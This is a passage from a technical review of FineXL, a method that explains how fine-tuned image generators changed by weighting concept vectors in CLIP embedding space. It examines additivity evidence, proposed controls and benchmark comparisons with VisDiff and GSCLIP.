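Two random vectors in a 512-dimensional space would reproduce about 2/512 of a third vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.06. CLIP's cosine of 0.79 is far higher, but random vectors are too weak a baseline. All three concept vectors are computed by subtracting the same plain prompts, which alone can make them similar.

If an encoder sent the plain, "vivid", "abstract" and joint prompts to four points at right angles to each other and at the same distance from the origin, it would have no additive structure. Any two of the concept vectors would still have a cosine of 0.5, and the best fit to the joint vector would have a cosine of 0.58 with it. Real encoders are probably not this bad, since Wang and Gao measured low average cosines between different concepts.

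As a control to measure the effect directly, one could fit the vector for "vivid and abstract" with the vectors for "grainy" and "cheerful", repeat this for many mismatched pairs, and compare the scores with those of the correct pairs. If the mismatched pairs reach 0.6, then 0.79 is a modest result. Comparing the leftovers across pairs would also help explain them. If they all point in much the same direction, the cause is probably the form of the phrase, such as the extra "and", rather than an interaction between particular concepts.

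As a second control, the researcher can split the prompts, using one half to compute the separate vectors and fit the weights, then using these to predict the joint vector computed from the other half. This guards against quirks of wording that would affect all three vectors if they came from the same prompts. It also tests whether the weights generalize, for example from portraits to landscapes if the prompts are split that way.

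Neither control addresses the fact that "vivid and abstract" contains both words. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that even an untrained text encoder with random parameters gives roughly additive embeddings when the phrases share words. For sets without shared words, such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", or countries and their capitals, the pattern appeared only in the trained encoder. The 2024 paper reports the same result in a small network, whose embeddings were nearly additive before training when each factor had its own token (the unit of text that the network reads), but became additive only during training when the factors did not match the tokens.

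Part of the 0.79 may therefore come from how text encoders process strings rather than from what the words mean. Running Wang and Gao's test on an untrained copy of CLIP's text encoder would show how large that part is. One could also replace the joint phrase with a paraphrase that contains neither word, such as "colourful and non-figurative", and fit it with the usual vectors for "vivid" and "abstract". A high cosine would be better evidence about meaning, although a low one could reflect an imperfect paraphrase.

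### Additivity across whole sets of phrases

The 2023 paper tests more than pairs. It takes a grid of phrases, for example every combination of three colours with two objects, and asks whether each embedding is a sum of one vector for the whole grid, one for the colour and one for the object:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{red car}} = \mathbf{u}_0 + \mathbf{u}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{car}}$$

Averaging gives the closest approximation of this form. The vector for "red" is the average embedding of all red things minus the average of the whole grid. Trager and colleagues call these vectors "ideal words", since they are not the embeddings of the words alone. FineXL's concept vectors are similar because they also average a word's effect over many contexts.

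Ideal words worked about as well as full phrases for recognising images. The MIT-States dataset has 245 objects and 115 adjectives, giving 28,175 possible labels. When CLIP compared each image with every full phrase, it identified both the adjective and the object correctly for 7.7% of the images. Accuracy was 11.5% with sums of 360 ideal words and 10.0% with separately embedded adjectives and nouns. On a dataset of shoes, full phrases did best at 12.4%, followed by ideal words at 10.8% and separate words at 8.4%. All the accuracies are low, but replacing full phrases with sums of ideal words reduced accuracy only on the shoes, by 1.6 percentage points. Ideal words, which are averaged over contexts, beat separately embedded words on both datasets.

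It is harder to tell how close the embeddings are to exact sums. For MIT-States, Trager and colleagues report an average squared distance of 0.23 between an embedding and its additive approximation, against 0.78 between two random phrases. The average squared distance between pairs is twice the variance, so by these figures the sums leave 59% of the variation unexplained. But the same calculation gives 143% for an untrained encoder on the shoe labels, and a best fit cannot leave more than 100% unexplained. If the figures are ordinary distances, not squared ones, the sums leave only about 17% unexplained for MIT-States.

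The 2023 paper also explains when to expect additivity. In an idealised version of CLIP's training, the dot product of a text embedding and an image embedding equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how likely the two are to occur together. Independent probabilities multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. Trager and colleagues prove that, provided the image embeddings span the space, the text embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the concepts are independent once the image is known. For "vivid" and "abstract", this would mean that for any given picture, a caption that says "abstract" is as likely to say "vivid" as one that doesn't. Actual captions probably break this condition, because someone who has already called a picture abstract may not bother to add that it is vivid.

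Additivity fails when words change each other's meaning. Given "a photo of a green house", Stable Diffusion tended to generate a greenhouse. When Trager and colleagues instead added the ideal words for "green" and "house", computed from five colours and four objects, they got houses painted green. Additivity was also measurably weaker in sets of phrases that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". The vocabulary of art has many phrases that are not sums of their parts, such as "pop art", "still life" and "magic realism", so a concept list should include each of these as a single entry.

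Adding ideal words also worked less well for unusual combinations. With three factors (colour, object and place), the sums produced good images for "on the beach" and "on a street" but not for "underwater" or "in a volcano".

One of Trager and colleagues' experiments comes closer to what FineXL does, because it adds a difference between images to a text embedding. The task was to find a photograph of a particular item of clothing from a description such as "a person wearing [the item] sitting on a couch". They embedded the sentence with the general word "shirt" in place of the item, added the average embedding of five photographs of the item, and subtracted the average for shirts in general. On a retrieval score from 0 to 100, this method reached 37.0, compared with 17.6 for the text alone and 28.4 for a method that trains new word embeddings for each item. The result suggests that a change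 measured in images keeps much of its meaning when added to a text embedding, at least well enough to rank photographs.

### Additivity in image embeddings

SpLiCE describes single images as sums of words, so it depends on additivity in images. Bhalla and colleagues test this by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter, then fitting the embedding of the combined image with the embeddings of the two originals. For text, they append one caption to another.

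| Material | Weights | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 and 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.45 and 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT-States | 0.48 and 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 and 0.47 | 0.88 |

Bhalla and colleagues interpret weights near 0.5 as evidence that the joint embedding is roughly the average of its parts. They use whole embeddings and not differences, so the baseline is again a concern, since even unrelated images have positive cosines in CLIP. If any three unrelated images have a cosine of ρ with each other, two of them fit the third with a cosine of

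$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

This is 0.58 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.76 for ρ = 0.7, the same as the ImageNet result. Fitting each combined image with two pictures it does not contain would show how much of the 0.76 is due to its contents. Subtracting the average image embedding first would also help.

The concatenation test also checks an easier case of additivity than FineXL requires. Two pictures side by side keep their own colours and shapes, whereas a vivid abstract picture has both properties throughout.

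Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, but their sum generally does not. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes a method that adds the directions for an attribute and an object in a flat space tangent to the sphere, then projects the result back onto the surface. For small changes, the result differs only slightly from that of ordinary addition.

The most systematic measurements on images come from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026). The paper starts with a theorem about what an encoder needs to handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. Two concepts, such as "vivid" and "abstract", give four kinds of picture: plain, vivid, abstract and both. The theorem assumes that linear classifiers for the two concepts, trained on any three kinds, classify the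 fourth correctly, and that their confidence about any picture doesn't depend on which three kinds they were trained on. The paper proves that, under standard training, the four embeddings must then form a rectangle. The opposite sides are parallel, so the concepts are strictly additive, and the two concept directions are at right angles.

The proof uses the known result that this kind of training places the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest points of each. A step towards "abstract" must run parallel to the boundary for "vivid" if the confidence about "vivid" is never to depend on "abstract". The theorem covers any number of two-valued concepts. Its converse also holds, so an encoder with this geometry generalises in the required sense.

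This theorem gives Wang and Gao a better reason to expect orthogonal concepts than the paper they cite, because it concerns ordinary angles between image embeddings. But it assumes an encoder that gives exactly the same confidence after every retraining. No real encoder does this, so the theorem does not imply that CLIP is additive.

Uselis and colleagues therefore measured how close existing encoders come. They used three image collections that vary systematically, including simple shapes that differ in form, size, colour, position and orientation. They kept only the part of each embedding that classifiers use to recognise these properties, rescaled it so that no single direction dominated, and computed how much of its variation a sum of one vector per property could explain. This share, R², was 0.4 to 0.6 for models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random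 baseline. Every model beat the baseline on each collection, and the ranges overlap only because the baseline differs between collections.

The average cosine between directions for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained encoders and 0.32 in an untrained one, so training brings the directions closer to right angles. Encoders with a higher R² were also better at recognising properties in combinations that the classifiers had not seen, so R² measures something useful.

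An R² of 0.4 to 0.6 leaves about half the variation unexplained. The properties tested were mostly physical, like position and colour, and styles may be more or less additive. To find out, one could repeat the pairwise test on images by having a good generator draw each probe prompt plain, vivid, abstract, and both vivid and abstract, with matched seeds. One could then compute the strict leftover directly from the four average image embeddings. An analyst would still have to check by eye that the generator followed both style words, because if it drew a picture that was vivid but not abstract when asked for both, the result would look like a failure of the encoder.

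### What a sum cannot express

A sum of separate concepts does not record which attribute belongs to which object. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same four concepts, so their sums are identical. Matching attributes to the right objects is called binding, and CLIP often fails at it when comparing images with captions.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces this failure to the link between the two encoders. Image embeddings and text embeddings each encode which object has which colour, but in ways that do not match. Text embeddings therefore cannot be exact sums of word vectors, because the two captions about cubes and spheres would then be indistinguishable. So some of the leftover in an additivity test may be useful information.

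For a fine-tuned model, binding matters when different parts of the picture change in different ways. Suppose one model makes backgrounds vivid and faces dull, and another does the reverse. An explanation that uses the concepts "vivid", "dull", "background" and "face" could give both models the same weights. Adding "vivid background" and "dull face" as single concepts, preferably with vectors built from images, helps in principle.

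Tests of overall geometry are unlikely to detect a binding failure. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared 26 image encoders, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and found no significant correlation between standard geometric measures and performance on a binding test.

### Mixtures and joint changes

A fine-tuned model that has become "vivid and abstract" may produce some vivid pictures and some abstract ones, or every picture may be both. In the first case, the average shift is additive for any encoder.

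Let **a** be the average movement of pictures that become only vivid, **b** the movement of those that become only abstract, and **c** the movement of those that become both. If half the pictures are vivid and half abstract, the average is ½**a** + ½**b** by the definition of an average. Now let the shares of the three kinds be p_A, p_B and p_AB, and assume that each kind is spread evenly over the prompts. Then

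$$\mathbf{s} = (p_A + p_{AB})\,\mathbf{a} + (p_B + p_{AB})\,\mathbf{b} + p_{AB}\,(\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b})$$

The first two weights are the total shares of vivid and abstract pictures. The last term is the interaction, and it counts only as much as the share of pictures that are both. With the earlier vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), this gives:

| What the model draws | Average shift | Best weights | Residual, as share of length |
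|---|---|---|---|
| Half vivid, half abstract | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% |
| A quarter of each: plain, vivid, abstract, both | (0.4, 0.4, 0.125) | 0.4 and 0.4 | 22% |
| All pictures both | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 51% |

The weights barely differ, although the first and last models produce obviously different pictures. The residual differs, but a procedure that keeps adding words until the residual is small would hide that. Fitting each prompt separately reveals the difference. The first model then gets weights of (1, 0) for half the prompts and (0, 1) for the rest, while the last gets (0.6, 0.6) for every prompt. With real, noisier pictures, a negative correlation between the two weights across prompts would suggest a mixture.

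Wang and Gao tested FineXL on several aspects at once by mixing training data. For a change in two ways, they combined images in one style, images in another, and images generated by the base model, and treated the proportions as the correct answer. Two styles at three levels each gave them six combinations. If a model trained on such data draws some pictures in each style, its shift is additive as a matter of arithmetic. FineXL's accuracy in those tests is then evidence that it can recover proportions, but little evidence about how it handles models whose every picture changes in several ways. Wang and Gao's introductory example, a model that has become both vivid and abstract, is more naturally read as one whose pictures each change in both ways.

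In theory, training on a mixture of datasets should produce a mixture of outputs, but whether it does in practice is less certain. *Diffusion Soup* (Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) compares a diffusion model trained jointly on several datasets with one made by averaging the parameters of models trained on each dataset separately. The jointly trained model samples from the arithmetic mean of the datasets' distributions, so each picture resembles one dataset or another. The averaged model samples approximately from their geometric mean, which favours pictures that are plausible under all of them, and it can blend styles.

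The average shift may not distinguish these cases either. Suppose a style were a pair of numbers, with one dataset scattered around (1, 0) and the other equally widely around (0, 1). The arithmetic mean of the two distributions has both clusters, while the geometric mean has a single cluster around (0.5, 0.5), yet the average style is (0.5, 0.5) in both.

Real diffusion models also don't produce a clean mixture. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) trained models on data made of separate clusters and found that the models generated samples in the gaps between clusters. The exact solution changes abruptly between two clusters, but the network learns a smooth approximation. Using the exact solution instead produced no such samples. Wang and Gao's models may likewise have drawn some blended pictures, perhaps especially after short training. Plotting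 the separate weights for every prompt would show how many.

### Comparing three fine-tuned models

The most direct test of additivity for fine-tuned models would train one model on each change and one on both:

1. Take a set of pictures and make three versions of it: vivid, abstract, and both vivid and abstract. Keep the subjects and captions the same.
2. Fine-tune the same base model separately on each version, with the same settings.
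3. Measure the three shift vectors with the same probe prompts and seeds.
4. Fit the shift of the model trained on both with the other two shifts, and report the weights, the cosine and the error of the plain sum.

The test uses no text encoder, so a mismatch between words and images cannot affect the result. A fourth model, trained on an equal mixture of vivid pictures and abstract pictures, would provide a comparison. Its shift should be close to additive if it draws a clean mixture of the two. If its shift is as far from additive as that of the model trained on pictures that are both vivid and abstract, the likely causes are blended pictures, unequal learning or noise in the measurements.

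Additivity can fail because of the encoder or because of training, and embedding the training pictures helps to tell which. If the embeddings of the four sets (plain, vivid, abstract and both) do not form a parallelogram, the encoder is not additive for this pair of concepts. If they form a good parallelogram but the three models' output shifts do not add up, the models have learned the combination differently from its parts. A style that is both vivid and abstract may also take longer to learn, so models trained for the same number of steps may not have made equal progress. Measuring the shifts at several points in training is therefore sensible before concluding anything from weights below 1.

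Repeating each fine-tune with a different random seed would show how high the cosine could be in practice. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) did this for CLIP-type models fine-tuned to classify satellite images and textures. It described each model by how fine-tuning changed the match between images and prompts. Across 18 pairs of seeds, the descriptions of two models trained on the same task had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97, while their parameter updates had a cosine of 0.14 to 0.24. If image generators behave similarly, comparing their outputs is much more informative than comparing their parameters, and a cosine of about 0.95 is the most one could expect in the three-model test.

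No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest work combines separately trained models and measures image quality. Biggs and colleagues fine-tuned nine versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on categories such as food and vehicles. The model they made by averaging all nine scored 0.45 on Image Reward, a measure of human preference, while a model trained on all the categories together scored 0.34. However, the latter model learned from a mixture of the categories, and they did not compare the models' output shifts.

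*Cones* (2023) is closer in one respect, because it aims to put two subjects, such as a particular cat and a wooden pot, in one picture. It finds a small group of neurons for each subject and combines the groups. The cat and the pot shared only 2.42% of their neurons, and combining the groups and then training a little further worked slightly better than learning both subjects from scratch. This comparison also concerns neurons and picture quality.

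Adding LoRA adapters differs from adding shift vectors, but its failures suggest which combinations to test. *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026) gives a first-order argument that small parameter updates have roughly additive effects on a model's output. In practice, *LILAC* (2026) found that a CLIP-based measure of subject preservation fell from 0.81 with two merged adapters to 0.73 with three and 0.69 with four. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that interference is worst between similar concepts, such as two people's faces. A three-model test should therefore include at least one pair of related styles, such as watercolour and ink wash, along with an easier pair like "vivid" and "abstract".

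## How accurate the explanations have been in tests

The words and weights can be wrong even when the residual is small, and the correct weights for a model downloaded from the web are unknown. Wang and Gao therefore fine-tuned models themselves, controlled how much each one changed, and checked whether the explanations distinguished the models. They designed this test to imitate a user choosing among published models.

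### Two tests with known answers

In the first test, ten copies of one base model are trained on the same style for different lengths of time, for example from 20 to 200 steps. An explanation method gives each copy a number, and the copies are ranked by that number. The error is the average number of places between a copy's rank and its true rank. If a method swaps the third and fourth copies and ranks the rest correctly, two of the ten copies are one place off and the error is 0.2.

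The true order rests on the assumption that more training means more change, at least until the model overfits. Wang and Gao do not assume that the change is proportional to the number of steps. This is reasonable, but models trained for 180 and 200 steps may hardly differ, and swapping them is penalized as heavily as swapping the models trained for 20 and 40.

The second test varies two styles at once, using the six training mixtures described earlier (two styles at three levels each). The method has to identify which mixture the model learned from, and a random guess would be right one time in six.

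Both tests use three sets of images. For the synthetic set, Wang and Gao wrote 15 style descriptions by hand, added them to captions of everyday photographs, and generated 400 images. Since each of these styles began as a phrase, words should describe them unusually well. The style transfer set has 2,500 images, captioned by a model called BLIP-2. The third set comes from WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 paintings. Wang and Gao used the 15 artists with the most works and treated each artist as one style. This set is probably the closest of the three to what people use when they fine-tune a model on an illustrator's work.

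### The competing methods

Wang and Gao compared FineXL with five other methods. The simplest, which they call the naive method, uses GPT-4o to list the aspects that changed and score each one. Diff Caption and Chg2Cap are trained networks that describe the difference between two images, so their descriptions can present a difference found only in that pair as a general change. VisDiff and GSCLIP, the stronger competitors, compare whole sets of images.

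VisDiff is the caption-based method of Dunlap and colleagues, whose experiments with subtracting average embeddings came up earlier. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20 images at random from each set and have BLIP-2 caption them.
2. Give both lists of captions to GPT-4, which proposes ten short descriptions that fit the first set better than the second.
3. Repeat this for three rounds with new samples and pool the proposals.
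4. Use CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each description and every image in both sets.
5. Discard descriptions whose similarities do not differ significantly between the sets, and rank the rest by how well they separate the sets.

AUROC measures separation as the probability that a random image from the first set matches the description better than a random image from the second. A description that fits both sets equally well would score about 0.5. Suppose three images from the fine-tuned model have similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 with "vivid colours", and three from the base model have 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22. The fine-tuned model's image has the higher similarity in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

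Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 judged each description and gave half marks for a partial match. On everyday images, VisDiff's top description scored 0.88 for obvious differences, 0.75 for subtler ones and 0.61 for the subtlest, such as salmon versus tuna sushi. On 37 pairs that differed mainly in style or setting, the top description scored 0.78 and the best of the top five scored 0.96.

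GSCLIP is older. Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, generate candidate sentences by filling templates with the labels of an image collection and by having the language model GPT-2 complete phrases like "a photo of a cat that is". They then choose among the candidates:

1. Pair each sentence with its negation, such as "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass".
2. Embed both sentences with CLIP and subtract one embedding from the other.
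3. Take the dot product of every image embedding with this difference, and drop the sign.
4. Run a t-test on the results for the two image sets, and rank the sentences by p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the sets did not differ).

The second step resembles how FineXL builds a concept vector. Dropping the sign in the third step is harder to justify, because it can hide a shift. If one set's dot products are all near 0.2 and the other's are all near −0.2, the two sets look the same without the sign. In tests on 100 pairs of photo sets with an average of 66 candidates each, GSCLIP's top sentence contained a correct label 30% of the time. Zhu and colleagues counted either set's label as correct, so this figure doesn't measure whether GSCLIP got the direction of the difference right.

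### How text became numbers

The ranking test requires numbers, but VisDiff and GSCLIP return phrases, so Wang and Gao had GPT-4o score each explanation from 1 to 10. The phrases often don't state amounts, so GPT-4o may give several models the same score or choose a score arbitrarily. The test therefore partly compares FineXL's measured weights with GPT-4o's guesses from wording.

Both methods do compute numbers internally, and the conversion discards them. A stronger version of VisDiff would keep one description fixed, for example "cartoon style", and rank the ten models by how well it separates each model's images from the base model's. AUROC is not ideal for this, because it reaches 1 as soon as every new image outscores every base image and cannot rise further. But Dunlap and colleagues also tried ranking descriptions by the plain difference in average similarity, and the score of the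 top description fell by at most 0.06. If **y** is the text embedding of the description and **s** is the shift between image embeddings scaled to length 1, that difference is

$$\overline{\cos}_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \overline{\cos}_{\text{base}} = \mathbf{s}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

This score is the projection of the shift onto the description, so it grows as the images move further. VisDiff with this score would be close to a version of FineXL that uses separate projections instead of least squares. Testing it would show how much of FineXL's advantage comes from the decomposition and how much from having a number.

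### Ranking ten levels of training

FineXL had the lowest error on all three sets:

| Method | Synthetic | Style transfer | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| VisDiff | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GSCLIP | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Naive method | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chg2Cap | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Diff Caption | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

On the synthetic set, FineXL reduces the error by 56%, from VisDiff's 1.6 to 0.7. The reduction is 24% on the style transfer set, where the best competitor is the naive method with an error of 2.1, and 36% on WikiArt. Wang and Gao report a 56% reduction on both synthetic and real data, but that figure is correct only for the synthetic set.

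The errors are easier to judge against chance. If a method put n models in random order, the expected error would be

$$\frac{n^2-1}{3n}$$

which is 3.3 for ten models. FineXL's error is about a fifth of that on synthetic styles, but 42% of it on WikiArt and 48% on the style transfer set. A method that could not tell the models apart at all, and so placed every one in the middle at 5.5, would have an error of 2.5. Only VisDiff and the naive method ever did clearly better than that on the two real sets, each on one of them, while GSCLIP did so only on the synthetic set.

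With fewer levels, FineXL's advantage shrinks. Wang and Gao repeated the synthetic test with three, five and eight levels:

| Levels | Random order | FineXL | VisDiff | GSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Every method's error rises with the number of levels, but so does the error of a random ordering. Relative to chance, FineXL is about equally accurate at every number of levels, while VisDiff's error rises from under a quarter of the random ordering's error to about half. VisDiff would have worked as well as FineXL for someone who only wants to know whether a model's style is mild, medium or strong.

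It is unclear how well these averages would hold for new styles. For a single style, the error of a random order has a standard deviation of 0.7, and Wang and Gao do not report how much the errors varied between styles. The gap between 1.6 and 2.1 on the style transfer set could be much less reliable than the gap between 0.7 and 1.6 on the synthetic set.

The ranking test also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to rank the models by the length of the shift vector. If models move further from the base model as training continues, this length should put them in the right order without any concepts, so even a list of wrong words could pass the test. FineXL produces many weights per model, and Wang and Gao do not specify which weight or combination of weights they used to rank the models. Choosing the weight after seeing which one best tracked the training steps would make the error look too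 small.

### Choosing the right mixture

In the second test, the methods had to identify the mixture of styles. The numbers in brackets are correct answers out of 18.

| Method | Synthetic | Style transfer | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 94.4% (17) | 94.4% (17) | 88.8% (16) |
| VisDiff | 77.8% (14) | 88.9% (16) | 83.3% (15) |
| GSCLIP | 77.8% (14) | 83.3% (15) | 72.2% (13) |
| Naive method | 72.2% (13) | 61.1% (11) | 66.7% (12) |
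| Diff Caption | 55.6% (10) | 38.9% (7) | 44.4% (8) |
| Chg2Cap | 50.0% (9) | 44.4% (8) | 44.4% (8) |

Wang and Gao publish only percentages, all of which are multiples of 1/18, probably because each set supplied three pairs of styles with six mixtures each. If so, one mixture equals 5.6 percentage points, and FineXL leads VisDiff by one mixture on each of the style transfer and WikiArt sets.

FineXL made one mistake on the synthetic set, where VisDiff made four. It made one instead of two on the style transfer set and two instead of three on WikiArt. The WikiArt reduction is a third, which is less than the paper's claim that FineXL cuts errors by at least half.

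Across all three sets, FineXL was right on 50 of 54 mixtures, VisDiff on 45 and the naive method on 36. Assuming both FineXL and VisDiff judged the same mixtures, the most favourable case for FineXL is that it failed only where VisDiff also failed. Five mixtures would then separate them, all in FineXL's favour. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of all five favouring the same method would be 1/16. So FineXL may well be better than VisDiff at this task, but 54 mixtures are too few to be confident. Its lead over the naive method is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

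VisDiff's 45 correct answers also suggest that the task needs little precision, since GPT-4o had to infer the proportions from text without any amounts. The mixtures may also be easy. If each style can make up none, half or all of the training data, there are six possible mixtures, because the two shares cannot add up to more than the whole. If the test used those levels, only one of its six mixtures contained both styles. As explained earlier, training on mixtures can also make the shifts additive by plain arithmetic, so this is an easier case than a model that changes every picture in two ways.

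### From the order to the amount

Neither test checks whether the weights are proportional to the changes. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 rank three models the same way as weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but a user would draw different conclusions about the middle model.

Wang and Gao came closest to testing whether FineXL's weights reflect the amount of a concept when they added moustaches to portraits. They made the edits by moving along a direction inside a diffusion model, which let them set the strength. At five increasing strengths, FineXL's weight on "mustache" was 0.04, 0.34, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. The weight rose each time, but very unevenly. It rose by 0.49 from strength 3 to 5, and by only 0.07 from 5 to 9.

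According to the FineXL paper, the generator and the encoder have different internal spaces, so the weight need not rise in a straight line with editing strength. The moustache may also have been nearly complete at strength 5, with stronger edits adding little hair. In that case, the weight would have matched the picture better than the editing strength did. This could be tested by comparing the weights with people's ratings of how prominent the moustache is. In a ranking test on facial features, FineXL's error was 0.3, against 0.8 for GSCLIP and 0.9 for VisDiff. The pictures came from editing, not fine-tuning, so the results concern FineXL's ability to measure a change, whatever caused it.

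A simple calibration test would need no fine-tuning either. One could raise the colour saturation of the base model's own images by 10%, 20% and 30% with ordinary software, then run FineXL on each altered set as if it came from a new model. The weight on "vivid" should rise with the saturation, and the other weights should stay near zero.

Users also compare models that differ in style, but the ranking test doesn't cover this because all ten models in a ranking were trained on the same pictures. Someone browsing a model-sharing site would want to know whether a weight of 0.5 on "vivid" means the same for a watercolour model as for a cartoon model. Testing this would require people to rate the vividness of pictures from both.

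No people chose models in these experiments, so it is untested whether a list of weights helps anyone choose. Looking at a page of sample pictures is a quick and familiar alternative. A user study could give one group the weights, a second group sample pictures and a third group both, then ask everyone to find the model that best fits a brief such as "slightly more vivid, no more abstract". It could measure how often each group succeeded and how long it took.

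### Other generators, and a change nobody planned

Wang and Gao repeated the ranking test with two other kinds of generator. ControlGAN is a generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. Anole-7B is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture as a sequence of tokens. Each cell shows FineXL's error, followed by the best competitor's.

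| Generator | Synthetic | Style transfer | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.7 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 2.1 | 1.4 / 2.2 |
| ControlGAN | 0.9 / 1.5 | 1.4 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 2.0 |
| Anole-7B | 1.5 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 1.8 / 2.3 |

FineXL has the lowest error in all nine comparisons, which is better evidence of an advantage than any single comparison. The reductions in error range from 21% to 56%, with a median of 30%, and the headline figure is the largest of them.

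The style transfer set was the easiest with Anole-7B and the synthetic set was much harder, the reverse of the result for Stable Diffusion. This may be because Wang and Gao trained only the part of Anole-7B that turns finished tokens into an image. That part can probably alter texture more easily than content, and the style transfer images differ mainly in texture.

Wang and Gao also tested FineXL on a case where nobody had set the answer in advance. They used it to explain versions 1.4 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, with version 1.1 as the base model. The results indicated that version 2.1 makes pictures with more vibrant and contrasting colours. VisDiff had already found the same difference between versions 1.4 and 2.1. Its description "vibrant colors" had an AUROC of 0.72 on the prompts used to find it and 0.70 on 10,000 new ones.

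The agreement is encouraging, but it only confirms a published finding. VisDiff also identified frames and borders as more common in version 2.1's images. Dunlap and colleagues checked this with a program that detects long white lines, and found them in 13.6% of the newer model's images and 5.4% of the older one's. Wang and Gao describe agreement only on colour. A feature that appears in an extra 8% of pictures contributes little to an average shift, so FineXL could easily miss it.

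### Newer tests of difference descriptions

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication of FineXL's tests. Several newer benchmarks test whether a method can name a difference between images, but not whether it can measure one.

The most suitable benchmark for image generators comes from a 2025 study by Dunlap and colleagues comparing text-to-image models. They simulated two models with one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, by adding an attribute such as "neon colors" to one of two otherwise identical prompts. The benchmark has 60 such differences, each mixed with image pairs that differ only in their random seed. VisDiff's top description scored 0.47 out of 1. CompCon, a newer method that gives a vision-language model the two sets of images for each prompt, scored 0.60. FineXL also gets its candidate concepts from a model that takes images directly as input, so it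 might do well here too. Adding the attribute to a quarter, half or all of the prompts would let the benchmark test how accurately a method measures the amount of a concept.

Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, rebuilt VisDiff with current open models and tested it on 320 pairs of image sets showing vehicles, pedestrians and other road objects. When the vision-language model saw the pictures directly, the top description scored 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the source of the images. The top description scored only 0.20 to 0.41 when the system subtracted average embeddings and had the language model put the result into words. FineXL also subtracts embeddings, but uses the result to weight words that came from looking at pictures. The benchmark results support this approach, at least for differences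 in content.

A method's accuracy on one kind of image is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets, and VisDiff's top description scored 0.02. The score rose to 0.10 with a captioning model trained on X-rays, then to 0.30 with changed instructions and a medical encoder in place of the general CLIP encoder. The full RadDiff system scored 0.47. FineXL depends on CLIP for both the shift and the concept vectors, so the encoder would need to be checked again before FineXL is used to explain a model fine-tuned on technical drawings or microscope images.

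Three of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and the researchers report checking it against people for two of them. On the simulated generators, agreement between GPT-4o and human judges was 0.635 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, close to the 0.667 between the human judges. Truetsch and colleagues marked more than 1,000 descriptions by hand, and their judge gave the same mark 80.3% of the time. For the X-ray benchmark, Shen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such judges agree with people. Wang and Gao don't report checking GPT-4o's scores for the competing methods against human judgments. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) avoids relying on such a judge for single pairs of images by using multiple-choice answers that people have verified.

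Truetsch and colleagues also tested pairs of sets with no real difference between them, which they made by shuffling each original pair together until the two halves were statistically identical. A method that showed all the pictures to a vision-language model at once still reported the original difference in 35% of cases, presumably because it detected two kinds of picture and assigned one to each set. The equivalent control for FineXL would be the comparison of two base-model batches described earlier. FineXL's stopping threshold is a fraction of the shift's length, so even if the shift were tiny and due to chance, it would keep adding concepts until they reproduced most of the shift or the candidates ran out. The weights would be small, but without this control a user could not tell whether they reflected chance or a slight change in the model.

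## Changes that an average over ordinary prompts misses

Wang and Gao mostly tested FineXL on styles, which affect almost any picture a fine-tuned model makes. Many published adapters make a narrower change, such as adding one person or cartoon character that appears when the prompt contains a particular word. A list of adjectives can't identify a particular face. Fine-tuning can also alter pictures of things unrelated to the training images. An average over ordinary prompts shrinks both kinds of change.

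### Behaviour tied to one word

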